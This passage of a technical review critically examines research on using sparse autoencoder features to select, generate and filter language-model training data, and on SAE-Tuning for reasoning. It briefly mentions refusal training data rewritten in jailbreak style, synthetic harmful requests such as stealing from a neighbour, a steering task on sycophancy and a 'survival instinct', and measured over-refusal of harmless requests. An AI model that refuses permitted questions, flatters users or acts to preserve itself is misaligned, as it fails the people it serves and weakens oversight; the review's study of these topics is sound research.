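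Length is hard to separate from feature coverage, because the number of active features in an Alpaca text correlates with its length at r = 0.92. Yang and colleagues use this correlation to explain why choosing the longest responses works well. It also means that selecting texts for many different features will tend to favor long ones.

The gap is much wider on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference answer. A model trained on 5,000 WizardLM examples won 19.6% of comparisons when GreedSelect chose the examples, 5.9% when they were the ones with the longest responses, and 4.9% when they were chosen for diverse embeddings. GreedSelect stays well ahead after adjusting for answer length. But this test doesn't include the longest instructions either.

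The benefit is also limited to instruction following. On knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, the team found only marginal differences between selection methods. For instance, the model scored 21.4% on GSM8K after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, compared with 21.3% when SimScale chose the 1,000 examples and 18.3% when GreedSelect did.

### Coverage within clusters

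*Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes MASS, a method for selecting data with images, questions and answers. MASS refines plain coverage by giving more credit for stronger activations and partial credit for features already covered. Its SAE decomposes the output of a separate embedding model rather than the hidden states of the model being trained.

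MASS first compresses the embedding of each question, including its image, to 32 numbers and sorts the examples into 256 clusters. Every cluster contributes the same percentage of its examples. Within a cluster, the method adds examples one at a time, and the coverage gain of candidate $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|\Omega_i|}\sum_{j\in\Omega_i}\frac{k_{ij}}{M_j}\cdot\frac{1}{n_j+1}.$$

Here $\Omega_i$ is the set of features the candidate activates, $k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$, $M_j$ is that feature's highest activation in the dataset, and $n_j$ is the number of examples already chosen from the cluster that activate it. Suppose a candidate activates features A and B at half their maximum, and three chosen examples activate B but none activates A. Its gain is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 × ¼) ≈ 0.31. Another candidate that activates only feature C, at 0.4 of its maximum, has a gain of 0.40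 if no chosen example activates C.

MASS then adds a quality rating from a vision-language model, on a five-step scale converted to run from 0 to 1. If the model rates the first candidate "good" (0.75) and the rival "fair" (0.5), the totals are 1.06 and 0.90, so MASS selects the first candidate even though the rival scores higher on coverage.

The team compared MASS with nine other methods on two datasets, Vision-Flan for general tasks and LLaVA-CoT for reasoning. Scores are averages over about a dozen benchmarks, scaled so that training on all the data scores 100.

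| Share of data | Random | Best rival | MASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Flan, 5% | 92.96 | 99.45 | 99.50 |
| Vision-Flan, 10% | 95.30 | 100.49 | 102.12 |
| Vision-Flan, 15% | 93.82 | 100.35 | 103.23 |
| LLaVA-CoT, 5% | 93.98 | 99.13 | 99.65 |
| LLaVA-CoT, 10% | 96.85 | 99.79 | 99.83 |
| LLaVA-CoT, 15% | 98.08 | 102.46 | 102.82 |

MASS scores highest in all six rows and beats random selection by three to nine points. Its lead over the best rival is less certain, because it is under 1.5 points in four of the six rows. On Vision-Flan, random selection scored 1.5 points lower with 15% of the data than with 10%, which suggests that noise alone can change a score by that much.

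A model can score above 100 overall and still do worse on some tasks. When trained on 15% of Vision-Flan, the model scored 31% higher, in relative terms, on questions about infographics than when trained on the full dataset, but 14% lower on science diagrams. When the team trained the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B on the same 15%, MASS reached only 94.2, compared with 91.1 for random selection.

Two of the team's ablations together give a rough estimate of how much the SAE contributes. With 10% of Vision-Flan, choosing examples at random within clusters scored 97.7. Adding SAE coverage raised the score by 2.3 points to 100.0, and then adding the quality ratings raised it by 2.1 points to 102.1. The team did not test the clusters with quality ratings alone, which would not have required an SAE.

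### Examples with the most prominent features

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, take the opposite approach. They look for a small set of features that is important to the dataset as a whole, and choose examples that express it strongly. Their formula for the importance of feature $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{\mu_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{H(F_j \mid F_j > 0)}.$$

The mean activation $\mu_j$ over the dataset is high if the feature activates often, strongly or both. In many SAEs, including the one they use, every feature's decoder direction has length $\lVert w_j\rVert = 1$. The entropy $H$ measures how much the feature's nonzero activations vary, on the theory that steady signals are easier to learn.

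In an invented example, two features have decoder directions of length 1. The first is active on half of all tokens, with a mean activation of 4 over the dataset and a standard deviation of 3 among its nonzero activations. The second is active on a tenth of tokens, and the same two measures are 3 and 1. If the nonzero activations are normally distributed, their entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which gives 2.52 for the first feature and 1.42 for the second. The importance scores are 4 / 2.52 = 1.59 and 3 / 1.42 = 2.11, so the second feature ranks higher because its activations vary less, even though it is active less often.

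This kind of entropy falls to zero when the standard deviation is about 0.24 and is negative below that, so Swift and Psounis set a minimum of 0.01 in their final ranking. A feature with a mean of only 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would then score 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 and outrank both of the others. They do not report how many features have an entropy below this minimum.

The method runs the whole dataset through Gemma 3 12B and a public SAE for its middle layer. It selects the four most important features, adds a random one for diversity, and averages the five activations at the last token of each example. The training set is the 100 examples with the highest averages, in descending order.

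The top-ranked features are odd. The same four ranked highest on both UltraChat and Alpaca. One is labelled "possessive 's", two have labels about numbers next to quotation marks, and the fourth has no label. Three of the four have no public record of the texts that activate them, so their labels are hard to check. In a preliminary run on Alpaca, using only the top feature gave identical scores to using five on every benchmark. Most likely, both settings chose the same 100 examples, which would mean that the feature labelled as a possessive determined the selection almost by itself.

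### Results with 100 examples

Swift and Psounis tested their method on two model-dataset pairs, with three random seeds each. They compared it with random selection and two established methods, GRAPE and S2L. GRAPE selects examples close to what the target model would already write, while S2L uses how the loss on each example changes as a small model trains. All four subsets had 100 examples of 256 tokens.

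They measured performance on AlpacaEval, using 300 prompts, and on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks, including GPQA and hard mathematics. Both scores are percentages.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat: AlpacaEval | Leaderboard | Qwen3-8B on Alpaca: AlpacaEval | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
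| 100 by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 by Follow the Features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

On Llama, the subset chosen by features produced the lowest Leaderboard score in the table, below random selection and more than three points below the full dataset. It had the highest AlpacaEval win rate, but that rate was only 0.95%, or about three wins per run on 300 prompts, compared with about one each for GRAPE and the full dataset. Swift and Psounis combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is close to twice the smaller score when the other is much larger, so a difference of about two wins gives the feature-chosen subset an advantage of over 230% against GRAPE.

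On Qwen, feature selection beat random selection by 1.7 points on AlpacaEval and 0.4 on the Leaderboard. GRAPE and S2L beat feature selection on AlpacaEval, and all three methods were within 0.1 points of each other on the Leaderboard. The paper's abstract emphasises a 1.59-point gain over full-data training in the harmonic mean. All of that gain comes from AlpacaEval, where training on 100 random examples scored within 0.2 points of training on the full dataset. On the Leaderboard, full-data training scored 1.4 points higher than feature selection.

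With a batch size of 32, a run on 100 examples takes at most four training steps, so none of these subsets can change a model much. Larger subsets would be a more practical test, but the method did worse on them. In trials on Alpaca with SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the method's harmonic mean with 100 examples was 4.2, against 2.8 for random selection. With 1,000 examples the two were nearly level, at 2.9 and 2.8, and with 10,000 random selection scored higher, at 4.4 against 3.8. Swift and Psounis suspect that they replaced too many important features with random ones at the larger sizes. They ran these trials before the main experiments, for which they chose 100 examples, the size that favoured their method.

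The entropy term also accounts for little of the gain. Removing it lowered SmolLM3's AlpacaEval score from 2.24% to 1.96%, a difference of less than one prompt in 300.

### Finding examples that resemble a few seeds

A developer who wants a small model for one field has a different problem, because most of a general dataset is irrelevant. Bhattacharyya and Kim (2025), in *FineScope*, start from about ten sample questions and look for similar examples in a large mixed dataset. They represent each example by its SAE activations and score it by its cosine similarity to the closest seed:

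$$s(x) = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{seeds}} \cos\big(z(x), z(t)\big).$$

Using the closest seed rather than the average lets the ten questions cover several subtopics. To save computation, the SAEs use only the 128 entries of each hidden state that respond most to changes in the input.

FineScope first prunes about 30% of the model's parameters, using the selected examples to determine which parts matter for the field. It then trains the pruned model on the same examples, with answers rewritten by the unpruned model.

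Pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on the social science questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 49.6% to 31.3%. Training on FineScope's selection raised it to 41.1%, compared with 40.2% for Alpaca and 39.9% for all of OpenInstruct, the dataset the selection came from. The selection's advantage over all of OpenInstruct was much larger on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Pruning lowered that score from 50% to 26%. Training on 1,200 selected examples raised it to 49%, while training on all of OpenInstruct raised it only to 30%.

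FineScope also includes the most direct comparison between SAE features and ordinary embeddings. Bhattacharyya and Kim repeated the selection with BERT, an older language model, and with a modern sentence-embedding model. They tested three models, pruned and unpruned, on three groups of subjects. SAE features beat the sentence embeddings in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.3 points overall and by 0.5 to 1.8 points for the pruned models.

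The advantage is consistent, but it depends on how the SAE was trained. When the team chose the 128 entries by activation size, the selection did worse than BERT in all 18 comparisons. The team also did not compare the SAE with the raw hidden states, so it is unclear whether the benefit comes from the features or just from using the language model's own activations.

Other parts of FineScope matter more than the SAE. For the pruned version of Vicuna, another of the three models, replacing sentence embeddings with SAE features added 1.2 points on social science. Rewriting the answers added 2.0, and guiding pruning with the selected examples instead of a general collection of books added 3.0.

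### Comparing the methods with each other

Nobody has compared these four methods with each other. Swift and Psounis discuss the coverage method but don't include it in their experiments, and none of the nine methods compared with MASS uses an SAE. The existing results give no reason to expect one method to be best in every setting. Of the three selection methods, GRAPE gave Qwen its highest AlpacaEval score and Llama its lowest, while feature selection gave Llama its highest and Qwen its lowest. Among the methods compared with MASS, the best one varied with the budget.

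Selecting examples also takes computation. Choosing 100 examples from UltraChat by their features took 6.5 hours on two GPUs, because Gemma had to process all 200,000 conversations. GRAPE took 14.5 hours. Both methods use far more computation than training on 100 short examples, so they save computation only if they replace a run on the full dataset. Feature scores don't depend on the model being trained, so an engineer can reuse the subset for another model, whereas GRAPE has to score the data again for each one.

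## Generating missing training data and filtering out unwanted data

Selection methods can only choose among existing examples, so if none of them activates a feature that matters for the task, someone has to write new text that does. In feature-gap synthesis, a language model writes this text, and developers use SAE features to decide what it should write about and to check the result. Developers can also use features to find text on an unwanted subject and keep a model from learning it.

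### From a missing feature to a new example

The method in *Less is Enough* starts from two datasets. The seed data are the examples a developer already has, and the anchor data are a broader sample from the same field. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run both datasets through the model and the SAE, and record each feature's highest activation in each text.
2. Show GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the ten passages that most activate each feature. It describes the feature and rates its relevance to the task.
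3. List the relevant features that some anchor text activates above a threshold $\delta$ but no seed text does.
4. Have a language model write a few texts from each missing feature's description. Keep the texts with the highest and lowest activation as a contrasting pair.
5. Show the writer this pair, have it write more texts, and keep the strongest of those that exceed $\delta$.

Write $F_{\text{anchor}}$ and $F_{\text{seed}}$ for the relevant features that each dataset activates. The missing features are then

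$$F_{\text{miss}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{seed}},$$

and the seed data's feature coverage is the share of $F_{\text{anchor}}$ that isn't missing.

Suppose the relevant features in the anchor data stand for insults, threats, burglary, exam cheating and drug sales, and the seed data activate only the first three. Coverage is 60%, and the writer has to produce texts about cheating and drug sales. With a threshold of $\delta = 1$, its first drafts about cheating have activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.4, so the drafts with the highest and lowest activations become the contrasting pair. The texts in a second batch have activations of 1.8 and 3.1, and both pass. If no draft about drug sales exceeds 1, coverage ends at 80%.

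The contrasting pair makes the writer more reliable. In an experiment on detecting toxic requests, the seed data missed 214 relevant features. The generated texts activated 175 of them when the writer saw the pair, compared with 149 when it saw only the descriptions. One missing feature activated on questions about robbing banks and houses, and the writer used it to produce a request for advice on stealing from a rich neighbour. GPT-4o mini, which rated the features for relevance, rejected one that activated only on the word "According". When two people checked samples of the features it had rated relevant, they agreed on 84% to 86% of them.

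*Less is Enough* also gives a theoretical reason to fill the gaps. It bounds the difference between a model's loss on the real task and its loss on the synthetic training data:

$$\mathrm{Err} \le 2C\,\Delta + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, and $\Delta$ measures how far the distribution of synthetic texts is from that of real ones. The proof bounds $\Delta$ by the mismatch in features plus a leftover term, which is needed because two texts can activate the same features and still differ in other ways. Writing texts for missing features reduces only the mismatch, so the bound supports the idea but doesn't predict how much a model will gain.

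### Results with 2,000 examples or fewer

The team trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which took about 4.4 hours on four GPUs. They compared feature-gap synthesis with seven other ways of generating data, each limited to the same number of examples.

| Training data | Toxicity detection (200 examples) | Reward modelling (300) | Instruction following (2,000) |
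|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0 | 62.9 | 1.8 |
| Full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 71.2 | 5.2 |
| Best rival method | 58.8 | 72.8 | 11.1 |
| Feature-gap synthesis | 62.6 | 76.2 | 21.3 |

The toxicity score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 7 because 7% of the test requests are toxic. The reward-modelling score is the accuracy of a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. The last column is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

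Feature-gap synthesis scores highest on all three tasks, but its lead varies. On toxicity it scores 3.8 points higher than SynAlign, the next-best method, and both scores have a standard deviation of about four points. On instruction following its win rate is almost double SynAlign's. A fourth task, steering a model towards or away from sycophancy and a survival instinct, provides weaker evidence because the method retained only three examples for it and another method's score had a standard deviation of 43 points.

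The paper's main claim is that 2,000 of its examples match 300,000 from Magpie, a method that prompts a chat model to produce its own instructions. With only 2,000 examples, Magpie's win rate was 6.7%. The figure for 300,000 examples comes from Magpie's paper, so the comparison uses results from two different sets of experiments. The student in this test was a base Llama model, not yet trained to follow instructions, and the default writer was an instruction-tuned one, so much of the rise from 1.8% to 21.3% may come from learning to answer in the writer's style.

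Gains on reasoning were far smaller. The team fine-tuned three models on feature-guided data and tested them on GSM8K and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.8 | 84.5 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.7 | 62.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 85.3 | 85.6 | 10.7 | 11.5 |

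On GSM8K, the gains are four to 20 more problems solved out of 1,319. The LiveCodeBench percentages are consistent with a test of 131 problems, on which the three models would have solved zero, two and one more. The team suggests that reasoning depends on processes spread over many layers, which features from a single layer capture poorly. The team did not compare its method with rival methods on these two benchmarks, so the small gains may not be specific to the features.

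### Features, relevance ratings and the choice of writer

An experiment on toxicity detection tested some parts of the method separately. Unlike FineScope, it included a test of raw hidden states. The team grouped the model's hidden states into clusters and generated examples for clusters with little data, which raised the score from 39.0 to 45.6. Generating examples for randomly chosen SAE features instead raised it to 50.6, and targeting the missing relevant features raised it to 62.6.

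SAE features were therefore about five points better than clusters as targets. Choosing the right features added another 12 points, and that choice depends on GPT-4o mini's judgement of what counts as toxic. The comparison has no control in which a developer skips the SAE, asks GPT-4o mini for a list of 200 kinds of toxic request, and has the writer produce an example of each.

Changing the writer, the model that generates the synthetic data, can change the score by about as much as the method's lead over its rivals. In a variant where the team trained only the classifier's last layer, feature-gap synthesis scored 49.1 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the writer, compared with 45.4 for the best rival. With GPT-4o mini as the writer, it scored between 44.6 and 45.0 at five randomness settings, which would erase the lead. The team ran most of the rivals from their original code, and those methods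 may have used different writers.

There is better evidence that coverage itself helps. In the same variant, the score rose from 45.6 to 49.1 as the team increased the share of missing features it targeted from 30% to 100%. The score also rose with coverage when the team kept the total at 200 examples, so extra data cannot explain the whole improvement. Among synthetic datasets for this task, coverage correlated with the toxicity score at r = 0.95, while measures of variety in wording or sentence structure correlated weakly or negatively. Coverage correlated less strongly with scores on other tasks, down to r = 0.72 for instruction following.

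### Safety data for Qwen3-8B

The Qwen team applied the same idea to teaching a chat model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, even those that sound alarming. Training data for this tends to miss rare cases.

*Qwen-Scope* chooses target features from an SAE on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, using a judge model to score each feature's relevance to safety from its description. For each target, a language model writes a direct request and then rewrites it in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into misbehaving. The pipeline adds a refusal if the request is harmful and a normal answer if it isn't. It keeps an example only if the prompt activates the target feature.

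The resulting data activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of synthetic safety examples written without feature targets missed a substantial share of them, as did real examples. But the pipeline writes examples for each target feature and checks whether that feature activates, so high coverage mostly shows that the pipeline can produce text that matches the descriptions. To test whether high coverage improves the model, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Alpaca examples plus various safety data.

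| Safety data added | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 | 82.6 | 76.3 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
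| 4,000 real + 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 | 77.0 | 76.6 |

With 8,000 safety examples, half of them feature-driven, the model came within one point of the accuracy it reached with 120,000 real examples. But accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 40,000 real examples than with 8,000, so a single comparison with the 120,000-example run is weak evidence that feature-driven examples reduce the amount of data needed.

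The most informative comparison is with the random synthetic examples, since both mixtures have the same size and the same share of synthetic data. Feature-driven examples raised safety accuracy, the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless requests, by 5.75 points. The whole gain comes from harmless requests, of which the model refused 20.5% instead of 36.0%. It also answered 24.0% of harmful requests instead of 20.0%, so it became slightly less safe on that measure.

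This result is still useful, because users dislike a model that refuses reasonable questions. But the method is meant to improve refusal of rare harmful requests, and the result doesn't quite show that. The feature-driven examples may have changed the model's general readiness to refuse, as well as or instead of improving its ability to tell harmful requests from reasonable ones. Comparing the models at equal rates of wrongful refusal would help to distinguish these effects.

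General ability changed little. Compared with random synthetic data, feature-driven data raised MMLU by 0.5 points and GSM8K by 2.6 points (34 problems). The GSM8K score was still two points below that of the model with no safety data, so the feature-driven examples reduced a loss rather than adding mathematical ability. The table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated runs, and GSM8K scores differ by up to nine points between models trained with different amounts of real safety data.

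### Detecting text to remove

Filtering requires recognising unwanted text, which is simpler than writing new text. *Qwen-Scope* builds a toxicity detector by computing, for each feature, the share of toxic texts that activate it minus the share of clean texts that do. The detector uses the few features with the largest differences and flags any text that activates at least one of them.

On 500 toxic and 500 clean English texts, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 with ten features or fewer. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the rule flags. Features found in English also worked well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. The experiment didn't include a comparison with an ordinary classifier trained on the same hidden states. Earlier work found that simple linear classifiers do better than SAEs at such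 tasks. Rathi and Radford (2026) took this into account when designing their method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

Rathi and Radford aimed to prevent a model from learning medicine while preserving related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, which small models cannot learn well enough to measure. Most filters discard whole documents, but an article about growing vegetables may mention salmonella in only one sentence. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens so that the model could still learn from the rest of the article.

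Rathi and Radford used SAE features only to label tokens. They took a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B and had language models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, of which there were 600. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were more than four standard deviations above their mean activation. Then they extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no labels changed. This way, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, rather than just "catheter".

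Running a nine-billion-parameter model and its SAE over an entire pretraining dataset would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a much smaller classifier, which then labelled the pretraining data. During pretraining, they excluded medical tokens from the loss, so that the model read them without learning to predict them. In some runs, they also replaced these tokens with a placeholder.

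### Effects on medicine, other subjects and larger models

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect of filtering out medical data as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the slowdown is 100. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

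The largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams. On everyday health questions, those with token filtering gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their scores fell slightly on biology, the subject closest to medicine, and stayed the same on other sciences and the humanities.

Medical knowledge was also harder to restore after token filtering than after RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token replacement needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as a model treated with RMU.

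Most of this effect comes from the filtering, and very little depends on the SAE, whose features are a convenient source of token labels. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, labelled whole sentences or documents as medical, and each token got the label of the sentence or document it was in. Classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse, and so were the filters built on them. However, the gap grew with model size, and the comparison stopped at 521 million parameters, so finer labels may matter more for larger models.

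### Adding and withholding with the same features

A feature for burglary can show a developer which missing training examples to write or which passages to delete. The same list of features could therefore be used to add an ability to a model or to withhold it. *Less is Enough* warns that its method could generate harmful content as easily as data for detecting it. This warning applies to its own toxicity experiment, where the synthetic examples include requests for help with theft and cheating.

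Data generation and filtering act at different stages, which affects what each can achieve. *Qwen-Scope* argues that synthesis works on concepts a model already represents but doesn't yet act on reliably. That would make synthesis a form of elicitation, and the small gains on GSM8K and LiveCodeBench are consistent with this. Rathi and Radford act before the ability forms. They use features from Gemma, which already knows medicine, to filter the training data of models that haven't yet learned it.

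Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't necessarily stop a model from recognising it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token replacement refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. They suspect that it had learned to tell familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful.

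They also propose that a developer could release a filtered model to the public and give trusted users a version with the knowledge restored. The developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch, since further training on the withheld text would restore much of the knowledge. It is less certain that filtering would keep the knowledge out of a larger, much more capable model, which might learn the subject from the few passages that escape the filter or from documents it finds with a search tool.

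## Fine-tuning a model around a frozen autoencoder

In SAE-Tuning, engineers put a whole SAE inside the model while they fine-tune it, then take it out. *Resa* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gives a small model the reasoning performance of reinforcement learning (RL) for about a dollar, which is probably the boldest claim in this literature. The paper dates from June 2025, and Wang lists it among the papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

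### The procedure and its loss

SAE-Tuning needs a source model, whose activations train the SAE, and a target model of the same architecture and size, which the fine-tuning changes. The main target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, or R1-Distill for short, with 1.5 billion parameters. The steps are:

1. Collect problems with verified final answers and no reasoning. In each text, put the bare answer where the model would normally write its chain of thought, and then again as the final answer.
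2. Run the texts through the source model and train an SAE on the activations at one layer, by default the twelfth of 28. The SAE has 65,536 features and keeps 32 active at a time.
3. Freeze the SAE and insert it at the same layer of the target, so that later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations.
4. Add LoRA adapters to every layer. Train only these, usually on the same texts, until the target predicts the same next tokens with the SAE as without it.
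5. Remove the SAE and keep the adapters.

Write $\Theta$ for the adapters, $\tilde{y}$ for the predicted probabilities with the SAE in place, and $y$ for those without it. Training minimises the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{y},\, y).$$

Wang and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning, but ordinary SFT makes a desired output more likely, and this loss never refers to a correct answer. Suppose that the right next token is "12". Without the SAE, the model gives "12" a probability of 20% and the wrong token "15" a probability of 80%. With the SAE, the probabilities are 40% and 60%. The loss is then

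$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105.$$

Training can bring this loss to zero by returning the second pair of probabilities to 20% and 80%, but the model would still prefer the wrong answer. The verified answers affect training only as part of the text that the model reads.

To explain this, the team proposes that some of the SAE's features represent the building blocks of reasoning. The target's activations have to become more like the source's to pass through the SAE undamaged, and the adapters store this change. The team compares the SAE to a teacher and the target to a student. The paper cites earlier work that adapted models to pretrained SAEs. Its new claim is that the model reasons better after the SAE is removed.

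### Results on six benchmarks

The team used two training sets, STILL and DeepScaleR. It tested its models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC23, MATH500, GPQA Diamond and Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Training added to R1-Distill | STILL | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.18 | 41.18 |
| RL by the teams behind the datasets | 44.86 | 48.74 |
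| RL with LoRA (the Tina models) | 48.16 | 48.38 |
| SAE-Tuning, Tina model as source | 47.28 | 48.95 |
| SAE-Tuning, R1-Distill as its own source | 48.06 | 47.41 |
| SFT on the answers alone | 39.00 | – |
| SFT on written solutions | – | 33.22 |

The Tina models come from an earlier project by most of the same researchers. The most surprising result is the 48.06% on STILL, where R1-Distill is both source and target. This practically equals the score of the RL-trained Tina model, although no model with further training was involved. The SAE in that experiment was trained only on R1-Distill's activations, so it can't have carried over any ability that R1-Distill lacked. If the gain is real, it comes from eliciting abilities R1-Distill already had.

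R1-Distill also already had a lot of reasoning ability to elicit. Like the distilled Llama model in the steering experiments, it had learned from R1's written reasoning, the kind of text that SAE-Tuning doesn't use. The paper reports no score for an SAE-tuned model that had never learned to write long chains of thought.

Ordinary SFT is a weak baseline here. When the training data has the bare answer where the reasoning should go, SFT teaches the model to skip the reasoning, so it is unsurprising that the score fell below the untrained model's. The KL loss doesn't push the model towards that format. SFT on DeepScaleR's written solutions did even worse, and the score kept falling with more training, reaching 26.45% after 7,000 steps. A fairer test would have used reasoning from a stronger model, or R1-Distill's own correct answers. The SFT results mostly show that these two kinds of SFT harm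 a model that can already reason, so they are weak support for the team's conclusion that the SAE is the critical ingredient.

In the rows for the Resa models, the GPQA and Minerva scores seem to have been swapped. The scores listed under GPQA are fractions of 272 questions, the size of Minerva, and those listed under Minerva are fractions of 198, the size of GPQA. Swapping them doesn't affect the averages.

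### What the dollar buys

Training a Resa model takes about 20 minutes, including the time to train the SAE, on two GPUs that rent for roughly a dollar an hour each. Evaluating the model costs another four to six dollars. Training the SAE takes little compute because it is trained only on the question-and-answer texts.

Wang and colleagues' project page compares this with "$2000+ and days of RL", and the paper's abstract claims that the method cuts costs by a factor of more than 2,000 while keeping over 97% of the performance. The 97% figure is consistent with a comparison to DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the RL model from the team behind that dataset, since Wang and colleagues' score of 47.41 is 97.3% of that model's 48.74.

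Cheaper RL is the more relevant comparison. Some of the paper's source models had only light RL training, which the team says took at most an hour on two GPUs. That would cost no more than two dollars at the same rental price. The paper doesn't give these models' benchmark scores, so it's unclear whether an hour of RL would have done as well without the SAE.

### Selecting the best checkpoint

R1-Distill's average score across six benchmarks rose from 41.18% to 48.06%, but two-thirds of the gain comes from nine problems. The tuned model solved three more problems on each of AIME 2024 (30 problems), AIME 2025 (30) and AMC23 (40). Because the average weights all six benchmarks equally, one AIME problem moves it by more than half a point, and its standard error is over two points.

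The team saved several checkpoints during each run, tested all of them on the six benchmarks, and reported the best. The four checkpoints from the run reported at 48.06% scored 48.06%, 44.22%, 46.91% and 45.60%, an average of 46.2%. The DeepScaleR model that slightly outscored its RL-trained source was the best of ten checkpoints, and none of the other nine exceeded 46.5%. The Tina scores also come from the best checkpoints, so this selection doesn't clearly favour either method, but it does favour SAE-Tuning over the untrained R1-Distill, which has only one score.

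Two figures in the abstract, 43.33% on AIME 2024 and 90% on AMC23, are even less stable, and they come from different models. After another 500 training steps, the model that scored 90% on AMC23 dropped to 62.5%, or 11 fewer problems out of 40, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 33.3% to 46.7%.

Selecting the best checkpoints explains only part of the gain. The appendix lists more than 220 checkpoints of SAE-tuned models, and only one scores below 41.18%. In the largest experiment, which applied the method to 26 different layers, all 104 checkpoints average about 45.5% and the best from each run average 47.1%. Selection therefore added about 1.6 points, leaving a gain of about four points. But all these comparisons use the same single score for R1-Distill. If that score was two points too low by chance, all the gains are two points too large, and testing more tuned models would not reveal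 the error.

### Testing the reasoning-feature explanation

If the SAE transfers reasoning features, a source model with more reasoning training should produce a better fine-tuned model. The team tested this with checkpoints from Tina-STILL's RL training, using both an SAE trained from scratch and a public SAE fine-tuned on the source model's activations.

| RL steps in the source model | Fine-tuned SAE | SAE from scratch |
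|---|---|---|
| 0 (R1-Distill itself) | 44.73 | 48.06 |
| 1 | 47.98 | 47.69 |
| 10 | 44.43 | 45.26 |
| 50 | 46.93 | 49.31 |
| 100 | 49.46 | 48.88 |
| 500 | 48.43 | 45.77 |
| 2,000 | 47.28 | 47.36 |
| 3,000 | 45.11 | 47.20 |

Neither column rises steadily, and differences of three points are probably noise. In the column for fine-tuned SAEs, a single RL step raises the result by 3.3 points and nine further steps lower it by 3.6, yet one step can hardly change a model's reasoning ability. The team interprets the peaks at 50 and 100 steps as a sign that light RL produces the best features to extract, but those peaks are no larger than three points. The first row also gives context for the headline result, because the same experiment with a fine-tuned SAE scored 44.73%.

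The experiment on layers tests the explanation more directly, because the team counted the reasoning features at each layer of Tina-STILL. It ran DeepSeek-R1's standard system prompt through the model and counted the features that activated at both the opening and closing thinking markers and nowhere else in the prompt. No layer had more than five such features. The definition is narrow, and a feature that only detects the two formatting markers would meet it. Ma and colleagues' tests showed that supposed reasoning features often respond to particular tokens.

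SAE-Tuning scored highest at layer 18 (49.42%), which has no reasoning features by this count. Layer 19 has the most, five, and scored 47.66%. Across all 26 layers, the count and the score are slightly negatively correlated (r ≈ −0.2). The nine layers with at most one feature average 47.6%, compared with 47.0% for the 11 layers with three or more.

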